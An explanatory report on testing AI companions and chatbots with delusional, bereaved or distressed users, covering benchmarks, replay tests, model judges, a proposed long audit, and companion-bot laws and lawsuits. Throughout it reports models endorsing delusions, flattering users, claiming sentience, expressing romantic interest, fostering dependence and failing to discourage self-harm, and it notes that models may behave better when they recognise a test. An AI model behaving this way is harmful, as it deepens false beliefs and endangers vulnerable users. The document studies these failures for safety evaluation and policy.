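*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. The user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion and finally proposes to act on it. The scripts come in pairs. In one version the user states the delusion and the plan openly, and in the other they hide both behind ordinary-sounding requests, such as asking about tall bridges in New York after mentioning a lost job.

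The eight models tested averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or adding to it). They suggested outside help in 37% of the turns scored for it, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. The models did significantly worse when the user was indirect. But the user's lines are fixed in advance, so the user escalates at turn 6 even after an excellent reply at turn 5.

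*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used a model to play the user, so the user could react to the replies. The researchers created 30 characters from 40 reported cases and gave each character two versions, one with a delusion and one without. Both versions became equally distressed over 16-turn conversations, and the last four turns were about suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

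Comparing the two versions exposed a failure that neither would have revealed alone. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, suggested help 37.2% of the time to users who were only distressed, but 8.3% of the time to users who were also delusional. It hadn't overlooked the distress, since the models recognized it about equally well in both versions when the researchers asked them to rate it before replying. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem, and they confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open models.

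The study also supports the distinction between acknowledging a feeling and agreeing with a belief. In the delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premise for several turns in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the other conversations, they were slightly more likely to (0.26). Several turns in a row of emotional validation went with fewer suggestions of help in both kinds of conversation, so validation didn't explain the difference between the two.

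The open models confirmed delusions less when told to check for a delusion and then plan a reply, but not when told to assess distress before replying. Some were poor at checking for delusions. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that had none.

Researchers can also test a commercial app with simulated users. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) collected 1,674 exchanges between Replika and nine simulated characters with conditions such as depression and eating disorders. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models in companion roles and found that risks rose as conversations went on. Some models with strong overall safety scores were prone to harms specific to relationships, so a general safety score is a poor guide to how a model will behave as a companion.

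### Replay tests

A replay test starts from a conversation that has already happened, as the experiment with Lee did. Anthropic calls this prefilling and used conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The test therefore measures how well it recovers from an older model's mistakes, but not how often it would have made them itself.

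A model's ability to correct course mid-conversation can be much worse than other tests suggest. In tests with a simulated user over dozens of exchanges, Claude's 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. But in replays of possibly sycophantic conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic didn't choose the conversations for having bad earlier replies, so some may have needed no correction. It also says it trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced that tendency in Opus.

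The most thorough replay test so far is *DelusionEval*, released in August 2026. It uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people, drawn from the chat logs that Moore and colleagues had collected, and tests for 16 behaviors. Some are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming a unique connection with the user, and two are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. It works like this:

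1. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages, picked those that clearly showed one of the behaviors, and removed identifying details.
2. At each of the user's messages, the tested model receives the stretch up to that point and writes one reply.
3. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply from 0 to 10 for the behavior. A score at or above a set cutoff counts as a match.
4. The software discards the reply and goes back to the original transcript for the next message.

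These are the rates for four of the behaviors:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
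| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

The last row misleadingly makes every model look like a great improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The researchers had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. The original chats may also have included memories or instructions that the test lacks. GPT-4o's new replies are therefore a fairer baseline for newer models.

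A combined safety score would hide large differences between behaviors. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seldom endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the relationship behaviors, such as romantic interest, in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

When the researchers then gave GPT-5.4 another 350 earlier messages from the original conversation, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about 4 percentage points and of relationship behaviors by about 6, even after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm.

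This is good evidence that long histories can weaken a model's safeguards, but the self-harm figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from 40 histories and six users. The 30.0% covers all points in a conversation, while the 41.1% covers only those with 350 earlier messages available, so people with very long chats may account for part of the rise. "Failing to discourage" self-harm also includes saying nothing about it. In the standard test, GPT-5.4 never helped with self-harm.

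The result also differs from the one with Lee, whose history made GPT-5.2 safer. Lee's 116 turns followed a single story that became increasingly obvious. Real logs move between unrelated topics, and a model may find it harder to recognize illness among recipes and work problems. This is only a guess, since the two tests used different models.

*DelusionEval* can't show how a conversation would have gone with the tested model, because the software discards each reply. Suppose the model tells Rafael that his radio isn't sending him messages. His next line in the transcript still answers the old chatbot, which agreed with him, and the history the tested model receives contains that agreement instead of its own correction. The test may be too harsh, because one good early reply might have prevented the next nine messages. It may also be too lenient, because the model never has to respond to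 Rafael's anger at being contradicted.

### The app and the developer interface

Most researchers access models through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of messages automatically. Ordinary users open an app, where the company may add instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 14 opening prompts for 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in a simulated user's messages by hand.

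GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which did slightly worse in the app. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the app is always safer.

The results also changed over time. A test in mid-August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior from GPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, using the same prompts and the same model name in the API, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar margin. OpenAI had launched a retrained version of ChatGPT's default model on October 3, which may explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, test reports should include the date as well as the model name.

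Averages can also hide changes within a conversation. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested help about equally often overall. GPT-4o suggested it most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the simulated user got worse.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give another reason to test the whole product. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai, had largely fixed the problem. A company that builds a companion on either model through the API would have to write its own instructions.

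Later models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, handled longer conversations about as well as Opus 4.8, but sometimes gave too much detail when trying to reduce harm. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 matched Mythos 5 in longer conversations and did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, including ones where the danger emerges only from context. These broad safety results don't show how any of the models would treat a grieving or delusional user after three months.

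Monitoring covers the real app, real memory and real users, so it is the best way to notice that something has changed. If flagged conversations double in the week after an update, the developer should investigate. The update may be the cause, or a news story could have sent more distressed people to the app that week. The developer can find out which by giving the update to a random half of users first, provided it has already passed other tests. Outsiders can't run this comparison. Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has affected a user.

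### How far to trust a model as judge

Large tests rely on models to grade the replies, because clinicians can't read them all. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works. Two people and three models answered seven yes-or-no questions about 64 replies to messages adapted from clinical descriptions of psychosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the people, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three models.

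Agreement depended heavily on the question. Gemini matched the people perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion. Embellishment may matter more for a companion because it gives the user new false beliefs to build on, and a reply can embellish a delusion and still end with a helpline number.

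Other judges have similar weaknesses. The one in *DelusionEval* was right 77.9% of the time. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, the judge's ratings agreed well with human ratings of safety but only modestly with those of empathy, which the human raters didn't agree on much themselves. Adding more judges may not help. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that models disagree systematically about clinical safety, so averaging their scores is a mistake when one model is an outlier.

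A judge can also apply a questionable rule reliably. Psychosis-bench gives its best score to a reply that challenges the delusion. Reese and colleagues count challenging it as a fault, along with giving any advice or asking about the belief. Their rules treat "What did you notice first?" as a mistake, though a therapist might well begin with that question. Clinicians helped write the rules, but the raters had no clinical training. Developers need to decide what counts as a good reply before they choose a model to judge replies.

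### Grief and memory

Grief is almost absent from these tests. The mental health section of a June 2026 Anthropic system card has separate headings for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating, but none for bereavement. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audits the treatments that chatbots recommend and does include a case of uncomplicated bereavement. Some of the sample answers list therapies for complicated grief, which a person with uncomplicated grief probably doesn't need.

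*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) includes a short conversation with a user who wants someone to acknowledge that "I lost him too." A leading model replied, "You lost him too." A small model began every turn with "Oh friend" and was offering unrequested suggestions by the third. The conversation is a useful test of tact, but it is too short to detect the mistakes that matter most in Maureen's case. For example, a test can detect that a model has reassured her about the ambulance for the thirtieth time only if it includes the first twenty-nine.

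Persistent memory is also missing from most of the tests. *DelusionEval* doesn't use it, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. But PersistBench, described in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), tests whether stored beliefs make a model agree with something false. It has 200 examples of this and 200 in which a memory might affect an unrelated answer. MemSyco-Bench, used in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), includes cases where a stored claim contradicts the evidence, and the researchers also ran the same questions without memory for comparison.

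These tests supply the memories in advance, so they can show whether a model misuses the note "user's brother is poisoning her food", but not whether a companion would write that note. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It simulates children, adolescents and other developing users who talk to a companion with memory, and updates their psychological state as the conversations continue. Across six models, it found that short tests can overestimate long-term safety.

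### What a low failure rate means over months

A failure rate that looks small in one session can become large over half a year. Suppose a companion has a 1% chance of a serious failure in each session, and someone uses it every night for 180 nights. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

$$1 - 0.99^{180} \approx 0.84$$

If each nightly session had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, about 84% of users would experience at least one over 180 sessions. Real sessions aren't independent, because memory and the user's own state connect them. At the other extreme, 1% of users might experience a serious failure in all 180 sessions and everyone else none. The rate per session would still be 1%, so a test that reports only the average would give the same result in both cases.

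A perfect score does not prove that a companion never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. At a rate of 0.1%, about one in six people who use the companion every night would experience a failure within six months.

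Showing with the same confidence that the six-month risk is below 1% would take about 54,000 flawless sessions, again assuming independence. A developer could instead divide the same number of sessions among about 300 simulated users, with 180 sessions each. The best statistical argument for testing whole histories this way is that each user counts as one trial, so the sessions within a user's history don't have to be independent.

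Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 70%, the bound from 3,000 trials rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its alignment section that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### An audit that lasts for months

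An audit for companions could combine the strengths of these designs. It would start with four kinds of simulated user, with about 300 of each kind if the developer wants the statistical guarantee for every group:

| Simulated user | What changes | What the companion has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved | Grief eases in half the runs and stays severe in the others. | No alarm in the first weeks, and a doctor suggested if severe grief persists |
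| Delusional | A passing remark in week three becomes a certainty by month three. | No endorsement, even when the user argues |
| Dependent | Sessions get longer, friends disappear, and the user tries to cut back. | Easy goodbyes and honest remarks about the pattern |
| Control | The user is just as sad, sleepless or excited, for an ordinary reason. | No treating the user as ill |

The controls follow the example of Aquilina and colleagues. Without them, a companion could pass by sending everyone to a doctor.

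A separate program should keep each simulated user's private record, including how certain they are of a belief, how they slept and whom they saw, so that the model playing them doesn't lose track. Simulated users can still behave oddly. In one of Kirgis's conversations, the user apparently kept typing to ChatGPT while calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. Clinicians should read a sample of the simulated users' messages before the audit begins. Auditors should also run versions of each user that accept a correction, argue with it or go quiet, because nobody knows which reaction is most common. *SimAI* (2026), which tested three models with 42 simulated users, found failures similar to those from expert role-play but says researchers still need to check such results against real conversations.

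Every user gets a calendar of 180 sessions with bad nights, anniversaries and weeks away. Most calendars cover six months, but the bereaved users' sessions are spread over fourteen months, like Maureen's. The companion has to receive the simulated date, or it will treat the whole history as if it happened in one afternoon. That requires a test version of the app with an adjustable clock. Outside auditors who can't get one would have to run the audit in real time.

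The companion's memory stays on, and it writes its own notes. The auditors also run a second copy of each user with the companion's memory off, to see what difference memory makes. They read the notes to check whether the companion has recorded a user's fear as fact and whether it has deleted what the user asked it to delete.

At sessions 1, 10, 30, 60, 120 and 180, the auditors save the app's state and send the same test messages, such as "Should I stop my tablets?", to a copy of it. Using a copy keeps the messages from affecting the rest of the run, and repeating them shows whether the answers get worse. Model judges also score every session on separate questions, such as whether the companion endorsed the belief, made its own view clear and let the user leave. The results should include when the first failure happened and how many sessions passed before the companion corrected it.

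Clinicians then read every apparent serious failure, every case on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of the sessions that passed, without knowing which version of the companion produced each one. The random sample is the only way to find out what the judges miss. If the judges pass 50,000 sessions and clinicians find two serious failures in a sample of 200, there are probably around 500 among the sessions that passed. Some clinicians should read one user's history from start to finish, because a gradual decline may not show in any single session.

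The developer should retest after any change to the model, the system prompt, the memory software or the safety filters. It can do a quick replay of saved conversations the same day. One run of *DelusionEval*, about 6,000 replies, cost between $34 and $228 depending on the model. A full audit with 300 simulated users and 20 replies per session would produce about a million replies. That would cost roughly $40,000 at the higher price, before counting longer histories, the simulated users' side of the conversation and the clinicians' time. It makes sense to run the full audit before switching to a new model, and to keep some of the simulated users secret so that nobody can train the companion to pass.

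After release, the developer should compare the audit's failure rates with those seen in monitoring. If real users run into problems that simulated users never did, the auditors should add those problems to the next audit.

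## Duty of care: laws, enforcement and lawsuits

If an audit shows that an AI companion starts endorsing delusions after three months of use, the law determines whether the developer has to act, and most laws on AI companions require much less than good care.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In the US, someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it owed them this duty and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Other rules for AI companions are narrower, and each would leave out much of a case like that of Rafael, who believes that his radio carries messages meant for him.

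| Rule | What the company has to do | What Rafael's companion could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Tell users that they are talking to software | Agree that the messages are for him |
| Crisis protocol | Detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service | Agree, as long as he doesn't mention suicide |
| Ban on manipulative design | Avoid tactics such as pleading with users to stay | Agree, as long as it lets him leave |
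| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm of any kind | Make mistakes that reasonable training and testing wouldn't have prevented |

Some American courts decide what is reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

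$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose retraining a companion would cost $5 million a year and prevent ten serious breakdowns. The company should do it if each breakdown does more than $500,000 worth of harm to the people involved. The burden also includes any harm the precaution does to other users. Messaging the relatives of everyone a detector flags would be cheap, but it could still fail the test because of the harm from false alarms.

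### New York and California

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Its main provisions are in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and *Notifications* (2025). California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Those that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions |
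| Main exclusions | Customer service, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, characters limited to a video game, and simple voice assistants |
| Notice that the companion isn't human | Every user, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person, and every user the company knows is a minor |
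| Reminder to take a break | None | Known minors, at least every three hours |
| Suicide protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with a referral to crisis services | Measures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, with a referral to crisis services and details published online |
| Reporting | None | Every year from July 1, 2027 |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Anyone whom a violation has injured |

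In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. In California, an injured user can ask for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

Whether these laws cover general assistants depends on their definitions. ChatGPT probably falls under California's law, because people don't use it only for productivity. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it designs and markets ChatGPT mainly for research and efficiency. New York's definition also joins its three features with "and", so a company might escape the law by removing unprompted emotional questions. Some of those questions, such as asking Owen every Sunday how he has slept, are among the most useful a companion can ask.

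California's annual reports will give the number of crisis referrals and describe each company's protocols. A rising number could mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting them. The number also won't show whether anyone called the crisis line.

The final California law omits two provisions from an earlier version of the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use.

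### The laws that start in 2027

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion bot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in Hawaii, New York and California are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| State | What stands out |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Companies have to estimate users' ages and escalate repeated or severe signs of crisis. Bots may not pose as licensed professionals, including dietitians and attorneys. |
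| Connecticut | Companies may not offer minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in any of a long list of harmful interactions. |
| Georgia | Protocols have to include escalation. Companies have to estimate age where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | The laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, as do Colorado's and Connecticut's. |
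| Oregon | If a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the companion has to do more, following clinical best practice. |
| Rhode Island | Minors get no extra protection, as in New York. |
| Washington | A companion may not expressly claim to be human to any user. |

All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Several extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, violence toward others or eating disorders. Oregon's rule comes closest to what clinicians would want over months because it takes account of what the user does after the first referral, but it applies only after signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

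The rules against fostering dependence mostly protect minors. In most of these states, a company has to take reasonable measures to stop its companion from emotionally manipulating a 15-year-old, but the same provision doesn't cover Nina, who is 41. Lawmakers may have found it easier to agree on protecting children because limiting a child's freedom to choose a companion raises fewer objections.

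Some details could still change. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for applying the state's law. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape new state rules to exempt some of their key products.

### Enforcement under older laws

Regulators have also used laws that predate AI companions. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no working age checks, although Luka said minors couldn't use the app. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

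Privacy law applies to companions because much of what they store is intimate, but the Italian decision didn't cover whether Replika's replies were good for users. A company could have a lawful basis for processing data, a clear privacy notice and strict age checks, and still run a companion that tells an adult his brother is plotting against him.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so they aren't evidence of wrongdoing.

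Complaints to the FTC deal more directly with adults. In January 2025, advocacy groups including the Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the agency to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for encouraging emotional dependence. Wired later obtained consumer complaints about ChatGPT, a few of which described delusions. In one, a mother reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Anyone can file a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to verify or act on it.

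In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", a phrase that describes what chatbots write rather than a user's diagnosis. The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release, independent auditors who could publish their findings without the company's approval, and a way to notify users who had received harmful replies. They wanted companies to handle these incidents much as they handle data breaches.

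Under the last request, a company that discovers an old model endorsed Rafael's delusion all summer would have to tell him, as the safer model did in its apology. But a formal notice from a company could frighten someone who already thinks strangers are sending him messages. Although the letter has no legal force of its own, it warned the companies that harmful replies might violate existing state laws, which makes it harder for them to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

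### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 and invited comments until January 25, 2026. They go well beyond the American laws. The draft would require companies to:

- Remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when either becomes extreme
- Have a person take over when a user explicitly talks about suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact
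- Let users leave easily
- Avoid services that damage users' relationships or manipulate their emotions

The draft would also ban companies from simulating an elderly user's relatives. At 66, Maureen would probably count as elderly, so a company couldn't offer her a simulated Alan even for five minutes. The ban would protect widows who might mistake the simulation for real contact, but it would also deny it to the many mourners who know it is a simulation. Regulators can change a draft after consultation, so companies should check the final text before relying on these details.

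The draft depends heavily on surveillance. To assess every user's emotions, a company has to analyze every user's conversations, and contacting a guardian overrides the user's wishes. A plan like Owen's serves some of the same purposes with his consent.

The EU has no law specifically for AI companions, but several general rules apply. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave. The ban on manipulation covers a technique's effects as well as its purpose, but it would be harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy, because a regulator would have to show that agreeable replies are a manipulative technique. Since August 2026, companies have also had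 to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless it's obvious.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. It counts software as a product, which American courts are still arguing about, and allows compensation for medically recognized psychological harm.

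### What courts have decided about Character.AI

The first major American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become attached to one of the company's chatbots and that its design choices led to his suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the defendants wanted the court to treat Character.AI as a service, as courts have usually treated software. The judge treated it as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, and kept Google and Character.AI's founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, had argued that Google gave Character.AI significant help knowing the dangers.

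None of this established that Character.AI caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company will keep operating while it looks for a buyer, and that Disney has agreed to license its technology for $20 million. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims may have to share whatever money remains.

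Bankruptcy can also turn users' conversations into an asset for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court any sale would have to address safety and privacy, including the chat data. If someone told a character about a death in the family two years ago, a different company may soon own the record. The states haven't objected to a particular sale, but they have reserved the right to.

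### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the private suits over ChatGPT and mental health are in one proceeding in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together 12 cases in February 2026. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination means one judge handles the shared legal questions and evidence, and it doesn't imply that any of the claims are true.

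Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs described eight of the original cases in their request to coordinate the lawsuits. Five of the eight concern deaths, including those of two teenagers. The plaintiffs in the other three are alive, including Allan Brooks, who has recovered from his delusion. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability fostered dependence, and that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT adequately or to warn users.

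Other plaintiffs describe delusions that led to different kinds of harm:

- First County Bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, as Carroll (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*.
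- Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to two other people's mental health.

OpenAI disputes liability. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is a fair point about complaints written by one side's lawyers, but OpenAI holds the chat logs and internal test results that would fill many of the gaps, and the public will see them only if they come out in court.

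A central question in the proceeding is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it's a product, the plaintiffs can win by proving that a defective design injured them, even if OpenAI was careful. OpenAI argues that it's a service, which would rule out a design-defect claim. The plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, but would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

They would also have to prove causation. In their request, their lawyers assert that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which is a stronger claim than the research on chat logs supports. But California law requires only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that a chatbot alone made a healthy person ill. Someone like Ms. A, who had lost sleep and was taking a stimulant, could argue that ChatGPT's encouragement was a substantial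 factor in her hospital stay.

The lawyers say all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released the sycophantic update. The date helps their argument, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A plaintiff who became delusional in July would have to show that the version they used was also defective.

A social media verdict may encourage them. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict supports the idea that a company can owe users a duty of care when it designs for engagement. But the case concerned features such as feeds, and a court may treat a chatbot's words differently.

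*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They accuse the company of encouraging paranoia and delusions, and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. A state that wins on the main charge will have shown that OpenAI misled the public, but not necessarily that ChatGPT made a particular person ill.

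### An adult who never mentions suicide

Suppose nobody had moved Rafael to a safer model, and his companion had kept agreeing with him about the radio from June to December. He has stopped speaking to his brother and lost his job. He is 38. He has told the companion all of this, and he has never mentioned suicide, self-harm or violence.

| Rule | What it would require for Rafael |
|---|---|
| New York | A daily notice that he isn't talking to a human, repeated every three hours in long sessions |
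| California | The same kind of notice, but only if he could reasonably mistake the companion for a person |
| Laws starting in 2027 | A notice that he is talking to AI, and possibly a referral in states whose protocols cover severe emotional crises |
| EU AI Act | A notice unless it's obvious, and an end to any manipulative or exploitative technique that is likely to cause significant harm |
| China's draft rules | Breaks every two hours, and an intervention if the company judges his emotions or dependence to be extreme |
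| Negligence and product liability | Possibly compensation, if he sues and proves that the company's failure harmed him |

Companies would still need suicide protocols in New York and California, but nothing Rafael wrote would trigger a referral, so he would add nothing to the count in California's annual report. He also couldn't sue under California's law, because the company wouldn't have violated it.

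The notice probably wouldn't help Rafael either, because he knows that the companion is software and his false belief is about the radio. Telling a user "you are not talking to a human" also doesn't correct a delusion that the AI has become conscious, because that user already agrees with the statement.

A rule about severe emotional crises could help on Rafael's worst nights, but he may be calm on most nights. The Chinese draft is the only one of these schemes that clearly requires a company to look for gradual change, and it covers dependence or extreme emotion, not false belief. If Rafael talks to the companion for twenty minutes each evening, the companion might never intervene.

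Negligence law comes closest to covering what went wrong, because it isn't limited to a list of signs. But Rafael could sue only after he had been harmed, and he would have to recognize that he had been ill, find a lawyer and spend years in court. In the meantime, the companion might keep agreeing with other people.

### The case for a general duty

A general duty of care would apply before anyone was hurt and wouldn't depend on particular words. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes one to protect minors. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm when designing and running a chatbot. They would also have to test it and publish the results. The organization notes that no federal law specifically requires such testing for child safety, and that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments.

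Much of its argument applies to adults too. OpenAI has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, so it can't easily claim that it couldn't foresee delusional users. Developers can also find and fix these failures much more easily than users can avoid them. Rafael can't inspect the training or compare failure rates over six months, and his illness makes it harder for him to notice that anything is wrong.

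A general duty based on what a company could have foreseen would also give it much less reason to avoid looking for signs of delusion. Many of the state laws protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to know their age, and California's requires actual knowledge. If they treated delusion the same way, a company could reduce its obligations by checking for it less.

### Objections

Companies can fairly complain that "reasonable care" is vague. Even clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is good, so a jury could easily hear an expert condemn almost any reply. Medicine has the same difficulty, and courts deal with it partly by asking what competent practitioners do. For a companion, the duty would be clearest if it required a process of testing long conversations with memory switched on, tracking known failures and correcting them before release. A regulator could specify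 audits of the kind described earlier. A company then wouldn't be in breach because of one awkward reply, but it could be if its companion agreed with a user for six months and nobody had tested for that.

The American Innovators Network objected that a later California bill, SB 1119, would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to an Assembly analysis. Scaling the duty to the number of users would reduce that burden, as long as small apps for lonely or bereaved people weren't entirely exempt.

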